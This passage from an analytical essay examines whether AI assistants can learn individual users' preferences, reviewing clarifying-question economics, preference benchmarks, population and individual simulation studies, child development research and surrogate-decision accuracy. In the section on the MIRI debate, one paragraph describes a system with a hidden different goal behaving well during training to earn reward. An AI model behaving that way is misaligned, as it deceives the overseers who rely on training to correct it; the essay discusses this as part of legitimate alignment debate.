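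However, users may misunderstand the question or misjudge what they want. If their answers are right 90% of the time, the value of asking drops from 0.6 to 0.34. Below about 77%, asking has no value, because the assistant does better by giving everyone long answers whatever they say. But a user's answer can serve many requests. If asking subtracts 1 point, it is worthwhile only when the answer serves at least two requests with the same preference.

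*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that makes this kind of calculation before deciding whether to ask or act. It also covers cases where users can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose that, in the 60/40 example, making a correction lowers a user's satisfaction by 0.3 points. The best first guess is then the short answer, since fewer people would need to correct it, and average satisfaction is 7.28. Asking first is better only if the question lowers satisfaction by less than 0.12 points. Guessing and adjusting may therefore be better than asking for a reversible choice, such as the length of an answer, but asking is much more valuable before booking a non-refundable flight.

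### How well models find out what users want

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on travel planning. A simulated user gave the basic details of a trip but only hinted at preferences. For example, a user who wanted direct flights might mention having a packed schedule. The assistant could search for options and ask questions before recommending one option for each part of the trip.

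Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered 26% of the preferences by asking, more than any other model. Between 74% and 82% of the three top-scoring models' searches were valid, but only 24% to 29% of their messages to the user drew out a real preference. Longer conversations didn't reliably help. Uncovering more preferences also didn't always lead to better recommendations, since GPT-4o uncovered slightly fewer than Claude but made slightly better recommendations.

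The users in this design answer even a direct question with a hint, which makes them more evasive than many travellers would be. Qian and colleagues report no human score, so the results don't show whether a travel agent would have done better.

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant can adapt to a user it has no history with, which they call just-in-time personalization. They paired questions in mathematics, science and social reasoning with invented users. On each question, a user cared about only some of 20 to 25 attributes, such as technical jargon or empathy. The same person might want precise terminology while studying for an exam and plain language in a medical emergency. The assistant could ask the simulated user up to five questions, and the user answered only what it asked.

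The researchers compared the answers each model gave after asking the user questions with its generic answers and with those it gave after seeing the user's full profile. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, or 29%, asking led to answers that suited the user less well than generic ones. Even the best combination closed only about 40% of the gap between generic answers and those based on the full profile.

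Models asked only 1.48 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when Li and colleagues forced models to ask more, results improved on social questions and got worse in mathematics and science, so asking too few questions can't be the whole explanation. Adapting to a user also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% of problems answered correctly with no information about the user to 61.8% with the full profile. Models therefore had some difficulty using preferences even when the preferences were supplied.

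The test's standard is uncertain too. The test used language models to label which attributes mattered to each user, and in a small check those labels matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The test may therefore have treated some sensible questions as irrelevant.

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, but tests from 2026 find similar weaknesses in newer ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave seven frontier agents 130 incomplete requests to carry out on a phone. The user's past activity revealed some of the missing details, but only the user could supply others. The agents had most trouble recognising which details they needed to ask for. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) also deliberately includes cases where a user's preferences depend on facts missing from the record, such as who will be coming along.

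Predicting a person's answers from records of their daily life also remains difficult. In *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which tested this with real people's survey answers, the best of 54 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 73.2% right even when given the full record and a summary of insights from the surveys. People don't always give the same answer when asked again, which limits how much a model could improve on that score.

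Even good questions can fail, because users may not yet know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping assistants and found that GPT-5.2 chose correctly 57.0% of the time when clarifying questions could reveal every preference. When uncovering some preferences required other steps, such as helping the user learn about the products, its accuracy fell to 27.7%.

A user's satisfaction after answering clarifying questions can also be a misleading measure of the answer's quality. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions improved the answer that followed and changed how people engaged with it. People who feel understood may check the answer less carefully.

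### Whether knowing what to ask requires understanding people

The calculation for the 60/40 example required knowing that users disagree about length, what share prefers each length, and how much worse a mismatched answer is for each group. An assistant that assumed everyone preferred short answers would see no value in asking about length, so it would never ask. Choosing questions at random is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because if 3 of 25 attributes matter to a user, asking about five random attributes will uncover only 0.6 of those three on average.

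An assistant can ask "What would you like?" without knowing how people differ, but the user then has to know what matters and think to say it. A good kitchen designer asks whether anyone in the household is left-handed, because clients may not realise that this affects the layout.

An assistant also has to notice when it lacks information. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of people's preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes couldn't settle. The models often filled the gap with an unstated assumption. For example, when they were given only a person's ranking of single items, they usually assumed the person would prefer whichever bundle contained the top-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. These were formal puzzles, but an assistant that fills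 gaps this way in conversation will not see a reason to ask.

An assistant still needs much less information to know what to ask than to know each user's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives every answer a range of scores instead of one, and trained it on anonymous comparisons. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. In one version, the content of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model learned from each set separately. The lower figure reflected the effect of something besides the answers on the judgements. The model can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, but an assistant could still use a wide range of scores to identify where a question might be useful.

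Premise 4 therefore holds only in a weak form. A system that can ask users for their preferences doesn't need a detailed model of each user in advance, provided that users can answer. To ask well, it must still know what people differ on and roughly how much those differences matter. But sometimes asking isn't possible. A wedding speaker can't ask every guest which jokes would hurt, and a doctor can't ask an unconscious patient about the risks of an operation. In such work, a system has to predict preferences about as well as a competent person would.

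## Whether preference understanding comes with general capability

An assistant that asks good questions has already learned something about how people differ. According to premise 5, it won't have learned this just by getting better at other things, so developers would have to teach it. The by-product view holds that assistants learn it without being specifically taught, and the argument for this view starts with how language models learn.

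In the first stage of training, a language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Its penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave the actual next word, and training adjusts the model to lower that penalty. Suppose a review of a bar is about to say whether the writer "loved" or "hated" the loud music, and reviewers divide evenly on this. A model that ignores the writer can do no better than give each word 50%, for a penalty of 1. If the writer has already complained about a noisy hotel, and 90% of people who make that complaint go on to write "hated", a model that gives "hated" 90% lowers its average penalty to 0.47. Training a model to predict the next word therefore also rewards it for inferring what a writer likes.

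People's wishes affect much of what they write, including love letters and objections to a neighbour's extension, so a model is rewarded for understanding those wishes throughout its training text. But the argument doesn't cover every possible AGI, because a system that learned only from proofs and simulated physics would get no such reward. The by-product view is most plausible for systems that learn from records of human life, as language models do.

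### The debate over GPT-4 and human values

GPT-4 prompted a dispute in which both sides accept much of this reasoning. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe, should now think it somewhat easier. In his terms, an AI *understands* human values if it knows what people consider good and bad, and *cares* about them if it acts to promote them. People have *specified* those values if they have a function they can consult to judge how good any outcome is. Understanding doesn't guarantee specification, because an AI that knows what people value might lie about it or stay silent.

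Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI used a story about a genie to illustrate how hard it is to specify what we want. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from the middle of it, and the genie throws her out. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean instead of what they literally say. He also thinks that, when asked which outcomes are bad, it answers about as reliably as an average person. He concludes that MIRI overestimated the difficulty of specification, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

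MIRI's defenders reply that they never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand people. They think the hard part is making it care about human welfare, because pressure to be competent tends to correct false beliefs but not wrong preferences. A system with false beliefs about its customers will make predictions that fail, and the flawed reasoning behind those beliefs would probably cause errors in chemistry and economics too. But indifference to human welfare wouldn't make the system any worse at predicting a comet's orbit.

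Some critics object that developers control the training signal, so they can penalise bad conduct as reliably as false statements. Defenders answer that a system with a different goal might behave well in training because it expects this to serve that goal, and it would earn the same reward as a system with the intended goal.

That disagreement is about serving preferences. Both sides agree that a capable AI would understand them, and Barnett opens his post by saying he isn't accusing MIRI of having denied this. He also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who concedes that he hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. So AI gained a working grasp of ordinary human wishes earlier than some experts expected, and it did so through training on text. Neither side offers support for premise 5.

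However, their agreement is narrower than preference understanding. Barnett writes of "the human value function", in the singular, and compares GPT-4 with an average human. Nearly everyone wants their mother to leave a fire alive, so an averaged preference model could get that right. But whether a particular woman would want doctors to keep her on a ventilator depends on her own preferences, which the debate doesn't cover.

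The defenders' reply also suggests that the by-product view might fail for individual preferences, because a system can correct a false belief only if the consequences of the mistake reach it. Training will expose a model's errors about what most people want thousands of times, but a model that misjudges one user may never be corrected if that user leaves without giving feedback.

### Predicting how populations answer

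If flaws in reasoning spread across subjects, models that are better at other things should also be better at predicting people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers to moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys. The participants came from more than 130 countries. A model read a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, then predicted what share of the group chose each option. The score is

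S = 100 × (1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U)).

P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every option an equal share. The distance d is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the two distributions to match. If 80% of people would flip a switch to divert a runaway train and a model predicts 62%, its prediction is 18 points off. Equal shares would be 30 points off, so the model scores 40. (In practice the researchers divide by a dataset's average distance from equal shares, since the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

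The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so the train example gives a fair idea of its accuracy. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than assuming equal shares. Each doubling in model size added roughly the same number of points. Extra time to reason didn't help, and Claude's score fell slightly with it, to 39.46.

For eight of the models, Hu and colleagues compared these scores with results on other tests:

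| Other test | Correlation with SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Broad academic knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 0.94 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.86 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 0.79 |
| Users' votes (Chatbot Arena) | 0.71 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 0.48 |

The first row is good evidence for the by-product view. Models with more general knowledge also have more knowledge of how people answer questions. The last row suggests that skill at mathematics is a weaker predictor of that knowledge. If so, developers could greatly improve a model's proofs without teaching it much about people. But eight models are too few to be sure, because a correlation of 0.48 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9.

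Predicting a whole population's answers doesn't require knowing how groups within it differ. When Hu and colleagues asked models to predict the answers of specific groups instead, the five strongest models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower. The drop was small for groups defined by gender (1.2 points) and much larger for groups defined by political outlook (5.0) or by how religious people were (9.9). They chose questions on which groups differ unusually widely, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

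Newer models are better at this than those results might suggest. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 saw a few examples and then predicted answers to opinion surveys. They got the direction of differences between groups right 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A statistical model using demographic data scored 76.8%, and a system the researchers built for the task scored 84.3%. But the general models did better on new questions, assigning 3% to 4% of answers to the wrong option, compared with nearly 5% for the purpose-built system.

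General models given only a few examples predicted the direction of group differences almost as well as a specialised system, so premise 5 looks false for differences between populations, at least on survey opinions in Europe. However, predicting the direction of a difference is easier than predicting its size, and a model can predict the direction by knowing a good deal of sociology.

### What training on human feedback changes

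Some of the training that makes models more useful may make them worse at representing disagreement. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, trained only to continue text, with the assistants developers made from them by instruction tuning, which often includes RLHF.

Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. On questions with two options, it disappeared when people split roughly 76 to 24, and the tuned models did worse than the base models when the split was more even.

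The researchers attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. A base model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to something that people do write, so it learns to cover the whole range of answers. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for concentrating on whatever scores highest, so if 60% of people prefer direct answers, the model can end up being direct 98% of the time. The researchers estimate that tuning added 6.5 points, probably by making models better at following the instructions, and took away 1.7 by narrowing their answers.

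Part of the pattern may come from the method, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of single words but asked the tuned models to state percentages. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a similar result on another test, Psych-201, where further training made models from several families match human behaviour less closely.

These findings complicate the by-product view but don't refute it, because general capability still helped more than narrowing hurt. Hu and colleagues also tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. It preserved the range of human answers better than ordinary instruction tuning did, but it predicted people less well overall, scoring 8.5, than the same base model trained as a general assistant, which scored 16.6.

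### Simulating particular people

A system can know how a population divides on a question without knowing which side a given person is on. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about one participant and predicts that person's answers to 150 questions without seeing any answers to them.

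| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Accuracy relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives similar relative figures from the original version of the study, about 85% for interviews and 70% for demographic facts. Giving everybody the same answers already yields 75%, so such figures are less impressive than they sound. A more informative measure is how much a prediction closes the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Demographic facts close about 5% of that gap, the interview half, and the interview and survey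 together two thirds. The remaining gap may be larger than it looks, since the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any prediction could reach, can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

This is the best evidence that the by-product view extends to individuals. Nobody had trained Opus 5.5 on other participants' answers to these questions, yet it could predict a person's views on topics such as religion or family from their life story. Given the life story, general ability was mostly sufficient to make these predictions.

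Training for this task took a weaker model slightly further. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 69.0% with the interviews and survey answers. After Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' material and their answers to the target questions, it scored 75.2%. With the same training but only demographic facts about each person, it scored 62.2%. The training therefore added about 6 points, and using the interviews and survey answers instead of only demographic facts added 13.

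The participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys didn't make the simulations of these games more accurate. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players chose the most profitable option more often than people did.

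Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results from a similar method. Each *digital twin* was a language model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills and economic choices. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to privacy, and compared people's responses with their twins' on 164 measures. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too.

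| What the model knows | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and answers are random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from 500 answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The correlation was higher, but at 0.20 it accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. An earlier test of twins built from the same data found 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own earlier answers, but Peng and colleagues note that it lacked a comparison with demographic facts alone.

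Interviews helped a lot in one study, while 500 answers helped little in the other. Opus 5.5 is a recent model, which may account for some of the difference. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey covers the kind of subject that people discuss when they talk about their lives, although Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Many of Peng and colleagues' measures concerned unfamiliar situations, such as whether to share a particular article. Models seem to be better at predicting what someone would say about a familiar subject than what they would do in a new situation. The failure on economic games is consistent with this, as is the SimBench finding that models predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Predicting what someone would do in a new situation matters more for an assistant that has to book a holiday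 or settle a bill.

### Preferences that users never state

Most users of an assistant haven't sat for a two-hour interview. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, a set of simulated conversations by Jiang and colleagues, most clues to a user's tastes come up while the user is talking about something else. For instance, a user asks for help polishing an email that happens to reveal what they like to eat. Later the user makes a request where taste matters, and the model has to choose among four sensible replies, only one of which suits that user.

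Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models were right 37–48% of the time according to the paper's summary, and versions of GPT-5 were right 40–55% of the time according to its detailed results. Removing conversations unrelated to the user's preferences made no significant difference to accuracy, so the models' main problem was interpreting the clues, not finding them.

Accuracy also depended on whether a preference fit the stereotype of someone with the user's background. Models were right 48.9% of the time when it did, 41.6% when the preference was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. They did worst at telling a user's own preferences from those of other people the user mentioned, at 17.5%, though that figure is uncertain by about 12 points.

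Attributing a friend's taste to the user is an error about what behaviour reveals. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found a related error in two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They described two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits more, since anyone would rather have 12 of something than 11 of its equivalent. Yet the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, as if people had shown a liking for them.

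Training for the task helped. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on about 18,000 similar questions to train a model with 4 billion parameters, very small by current standards. It scored 53.8%, while GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on the same multiple-choice test. The smaller model's higher score suggests that preference understanding does not come entirely from general capability.

But GPT-5 wrote and checked both the conversations and the preferences behind them, so the small model may have learned how GPT-5 hints at preferences as well as how people reveal them. Among leading models, the researchers also tested only OpenAI's. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) gives some support from another kind of data. Its model, trained on logs of user behaviour, was better than GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 at describing users and predicting what they would do.

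Researchers have given models released in 2026 different tests, which makes progress hard to measure. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds 200 users from more than a million records of social media activity. It reports that agents running models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still solve only a limited part of the test, and that ranking posts and acting without being asked are especially hard. Those tasks require more than inferring preferences, so the result is weak evidence about that ability alone. The activity is real, but each user combines records from about ten people with similar interests, which probably removes some of what makes a person unusual.

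*JARVIS-Bench* used data from 42 real people, who logged their daily lives for four to six weeks and answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. The 54 models averaged 34.8% when predicting these answers with no information about the person. The logs raised this to 47.2%, and a profile of the person added only 3.5 points more. The best score from the logs alone was 55.0%. These results may be somewhat inflated, because about half of the logged events were synthetic additions that followed from the person's survey answers, and removing them lowered the scores of four models by 2 to 11 points. The benchmark has no human score for comparison, such as one from a colleague given the same logs, so we can't tell whether 55% is poor by human standards.

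Within the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 generations, more capable models understood these 42 people better, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. In the condition that also gave models a profile and a vague summary of the survey answers, the three sizes of GPT-6 scored 64.5%, 67.0% and 73.2%, from least to most capable. Claude 5.5 models showed the same order, from 50.0% to 69.5%. But Claude Opus fell from 64.5% to 59.9% between versions 4.5 and 4.8, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 12.5 points lower than Haiku 4.5.

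Models can do well when a person's behaviour follows a regular rule. In *MyPCBench* (2026), agents had to answer questions such as how much a user usually tips from the user's records. Claude Opus got 9 of the 11 tasks completely right and GPT-5.5 got 5. This is a small sample, and the researchers had written the records to contain a rule. Still, inferring a habit from many examples is ordinary pattern-finding, and a generally capable system can be expected to get better at it.

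### Patterns and exceptions

The way language models learn helps explain why they predict the preferences of populations better than those of individuals. Suppose 95% of dog owners prefer holidays on which they can take the dog, and 5% would rather leave it with a neighbour. A model that has learned nothing about dog owners gives each option a 50% probability, for a penalty of 1 bit each time the subject comes up. Learning the pattern lowers the average penalty to 0.29 bits. Learning which owners are the exceptions could remove at most the remaining 0.29, and only if the text contained enough clues to identify them. Learning the pattern therefore reduces the penalty by more than twice as much as learning the exceptions could, and the pattern is far easier to learn because every dog owner provides evidence of it.

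Weaker results for unusual people can come from a lack of evidence rather than a fault in the model. Say an owner makes a remark that is ten times as likely to come from someone who would leave the dog behind as from a typical owner. The probability that this owner would leave the dog behind rises from 5% to only 34%, so the best guess is still that the dog is coming. A second, independent remark of the same kind raises the probability to 84%. Even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong about unusual people after one clue and usually right after several. This could explain some of the gap between 48.9% and 33.0% in *PERSONAMEM-V2*.

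This explanation is less convincing for the digital twins, since each had more than 500 answers to draw on and still barely outperformed predictions from demographic facts. They seem to have failed to use the evidence they had. Opus 5.5's results with the interviews suggest that more capable models are less prone to this failure, at least for opinions.

Premise 5 is therefore mostly wrong about how groups differ, because general models learn those patterns from text without being specifically trained to. Assistants also need this knowledge most to ask sensible questions. The premise is still open for individuals who depart from the pattern. General capability helps with them too, but unevenly, and it helps least when the clues are indirect or the person has to act rather than give an opinion. In those cases, smaller models trained for the problem have so far done better than larger ones.

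Even there, the step that premise 5 calls for might be small. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to outperform GPT-5-Chat using 18,000 questions and eight graphics processors. If their result holds for real people, developers could add the missing skill to an otherwise capable system with little data and computing power. But training can't supply evidence about a user the model has never interacted with.

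## What human intelligence suggests

People are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so we can use them to test the causal claim that other abilities can't develop without a grasp of what others want. If human intelligence developed from keeping track of one another's wishes, we would have some reason to expect that machines need to do this too. People are also the standard that an averaged preference model has to meet under premise 3.

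### When children learn that tastes differ

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave infants a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. Nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. For half the infants, she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and for the other half she did the reverse. She then placed her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some. Her request didn't indicate which food she meant, so the infants had to work it out from her earlier reactions. The table shows how many of those who gave her food chose the one she liked.

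| Age | She liked crackers | She liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% (13 of 18) | 13% (1 of 8) |
| 18 months | 76% (22 of 29) | 69% (18 of 26) |

The younger infants gave the experimenter the food they liked themselves, while most of the 18-month-olds gave her the food she liked. But this contrast is based on few infants, because 55 of the 81 younger ones and 23 of the 78 older ones gave her nothing. When the experimenter liked broccoli, the younger half of the 18-month-olds did no better than chance, while the older half made only one mistake.

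Later research supports the younger infants' failure more clearly than the older infants' success. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, gave the test to 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months, each with an adult whose food preference differed from the infant's. Fifteen infants gave the adult the food she liked, 34 gave her the other food and six gave her nothing. For 18-month-olds and above, Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, call the ability fragile and cite two follow-ups. *Understanding others' preferences*, by Kaminski, Stengelin and colleagues (2024), cites two failed replications. In one of these, *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018) gave 18-month-olds two kinds of test for understanding desires and found no significant relation between the results.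 The exact age at which children acquire the ability is therefore uncertain, but Kaminski and colleagues judge that children in Western industrialized societies have fully acquired it by the age of three or four.

Infants seem to notice individual tastes before they can act on them. Infants look longer at events they don't expect, so researchers can test what they notice. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reports that 13-month-olds don't extend one person's preference to another. Hobbs and Spelke found that 14-month-olds who had watched an adult reach repeatedly for one of two toys looked longer when she switched to the other. But when both toys were out of her reach and sight and she asked for help, 24-month-olds used her earlier choice to decide which toy to give her, while 14-month-olds didn't.

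Slightly younger toddlers can tell when a choice shows what someone likes. In an experiment by Ma and Xu that Hobbs and Spelke describe, an adult pulled six boring objects from a jar. If the jar held mostly interesting objects, 22-month-olds inferred that she liked boring ones and gave her one. If it held only boring objects, her choice was no evidence of her taste, and they gave her something more interesting. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 failed the similar test with two invented currencies.

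Infants may not need much insight into other minds to pass the food test. According to *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, an infant only has to associate this particular adult with broccoli. That would still be a simple form of preference understanding, one that doesn't require a theory of why people want things.

### How children might learn it

*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014) explains the change between 14 and 18 months as learning from evidence. Its model assumes that people like an option because of its features, such as saltiness, and usually choose what they like most. Economists use the same model to predict what consumers will buy, and it closely resembles the individual reward models described earlier. Infants may start with a simpler version in which everyone has the same tastes, because that fits most of what they see. As they see more disagreements,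 they move to a version in which tastes vary.

An example with invented numbers shows why disagreements matter so much. Suppose people choosing between a toy dog and a toy truck pick their favourite 90% of the time. A child thinks that either everyone has the same favourite or each person is equally likely to favour either toy. One adult then picks the dog three times, and another picks the truck three times. These choices are about 180 times more likely if favourites vary than if everyone shares one. A child who began 95% sure that everyone had the same favourite would now be about 90% sure that favourites vary. If both adults had picked the dog every time, their choices would have been only twice as likely under a shared favourite as under varying ones.

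Doan and colleagues tested the idea on 40 infants who had failed the food test. Half saw two adults like different toys, and one of the adults also disagreed with the infant about food. The other half saw the adults like the same toys, and one of the adults agreed with the infant about food. Immediately afterwards, 7 of the 20 infants in each group gave the adult the food she liked. A day later, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement did so, compared with 7 of the 20 who had seen agreement.

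The sample is small, and it isn't clear why the effect took a day to appear. Still, the infants seem to have learned that tastes can differ without learning any particular person's tastes, since they didn't reliably remember which adult liked which toy. An assistant needs the same general knowledge to ask sensible questions, and these infants apparently acquired it from a handful of examples.

Children learn that tastes differ long before they can do algebra or hold a job. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. But the order in which abilities usually appear doesn't show that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, most children walk before they speak in sentences, yet children who can't walk still learn to speak.

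### Whether social life made people intelligent

A stronger argument for the causal claim comes from evolution. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey pointed out that apes do well on laboratory puzzles that seem much harder than finding food in the wild. He proposed that their hardest problems come from dealing with one another. An ape that wants to keep an ally or avoid a fight has to anticipate what other apes will do while they try to anticipate what it will do. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain.

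Later studies have weakened the evidence for a link between brain size and social life. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) modelled the energy that a growing brain uses and the benefits it brings. Their model produced human-sized brains when about 60% of the challenges were ecological (such as finding food), 30% required cooperation and 10% came from competition between groups. On this evidence, social life contributed to human intelligence but probably wasn't its main cause.

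Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children averaged 74% and the apes about half that. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

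If they are right, social skills are a step toward human intelligence. Critics objected that humans ran all the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. The tasks measured imitation, communication and the reading of intentions, but a child can learn to use a tool by watching an adult without knowing whether the adult enjoys using it.

Kaminski and colleagues tested preferences directly, with 71 children aged 5 to 11 in Germany, Namibia and Samoa and 25 apes of four species. A participant and an adult rival shared two cups, one containing the participant's favourite food and the other their least favourite. The rival chose first, out of the participant's sight. The participant could then choose one of the shared cups or a third cup, out of the rival's reach, that held a food the participant liked moderately. The favourite was probably gone if the rival had the same tastes, which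 made the third cup the safer choice, but it was probably still there if the rival had the opposite tastes.

Children in all three societies took their rival's tastes into account. They chose the third cup in 60% to 80% of trials when the rival shared their tastes, and in 18% to 33% when the rival had opposite tastes. The apes mostly chose their favourite in both cases. Kaminski and colleagues suggest that understanding others' food preferences may be unique to humans among the great apes, but acknowledge that the samples were small and that the apes may have struggled to resist their favourite food. In an earlier experiment they describe, apes seemed to infer from a person's look of pleasure or disgust which food the person had eaten, though the apes may have been reacting to the emotion itself.

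Even if only humans can learn how preferences differ between people, that wouldn't show that this ability made us intelligent, because language and a long childhood also set humans apart. If it did help, machines still might not share our need for it. A child depends on other people because one lifetime is too short to rediscover what a culture knows, whereas a language model gets much of that knowledge from text.

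Since that text is a product of social life, the evolutionary argument fits the by-product view at least as well as it fits premise 5. If general intelligence and social understanding developed together in our ancestors, they did not need a separate step to understand preferences.

### Intelligence that grows among other agents

Some AI researchers think machines may also need social interaction to develop general intelligence. Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2023) argue that the main limit on AI is becoming its ability to generate new data, rather than its ability to absorb existing data, and that agents who interact can keep generating new data. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2019) call a series of challenges that arises from such interaction an *autocurriculum*. When one agent finds a better strategy, the others face a harder problem, and their answer to it creates a new problem for the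 first.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows how much a learner can gain from an opponent that improves along with it. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it surpassed the best human players. But the rules gave the two sides opposite goals, so AlphaZero didn't have to learn what a particular player wanted.

Agents would have to learn one another's tastes in a world where tastes differ and cooperation helps. Suppose two agents divide a basket of apples and pears every day, and one prefers apples while the other prefers pears. Both do better once each has learned what the other likes. If new partners with different tastes keep arriving, an agent that expects tastes to differ will adapt faster than one that assumes everyone likes apples. But understanding preferences is useful in such a world only because its designers gave the agents different tastes.

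A developer who took this route might therefore or might not produce an understanding of preferences as a by-product. The argument also doesn't show that the route is necessary. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues present social interaction as *a* path to human-like AI, which leaves room for others. Language models have acquired much of their ability from text and from problems with checkable answers, without being trained in a society of agents.

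### How well people predict one another

Doctors often ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have wanted. To find out how often relatives are right, researchers ask patients which treatments they would accept in imagined situations, and ask the people who would decide for them to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and decision-makers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the decision-maker or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

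William Smucker and colleagues (2000) compared such predictions with simply assuming that each patient wanted what most patients wanted. This assumption was about as accurate as the people the patients had chosen to decide for them. That is a serious problem for premise 3, because an averaged preference model seems to predict a patient's wishes about as well as someone who has known the patient for years, even when the choices are deeply personal and the patient can't be asked.

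Two methods with the same average accuracy can, however, fail different people. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator, always predicting refusal is right 70% of the time but wrong for every patient who would accept one. Relatives might also be right 70% of the time and still recognise some of those patients, because their guesses, unlike a fixed prediction, can reflect something about the individual.

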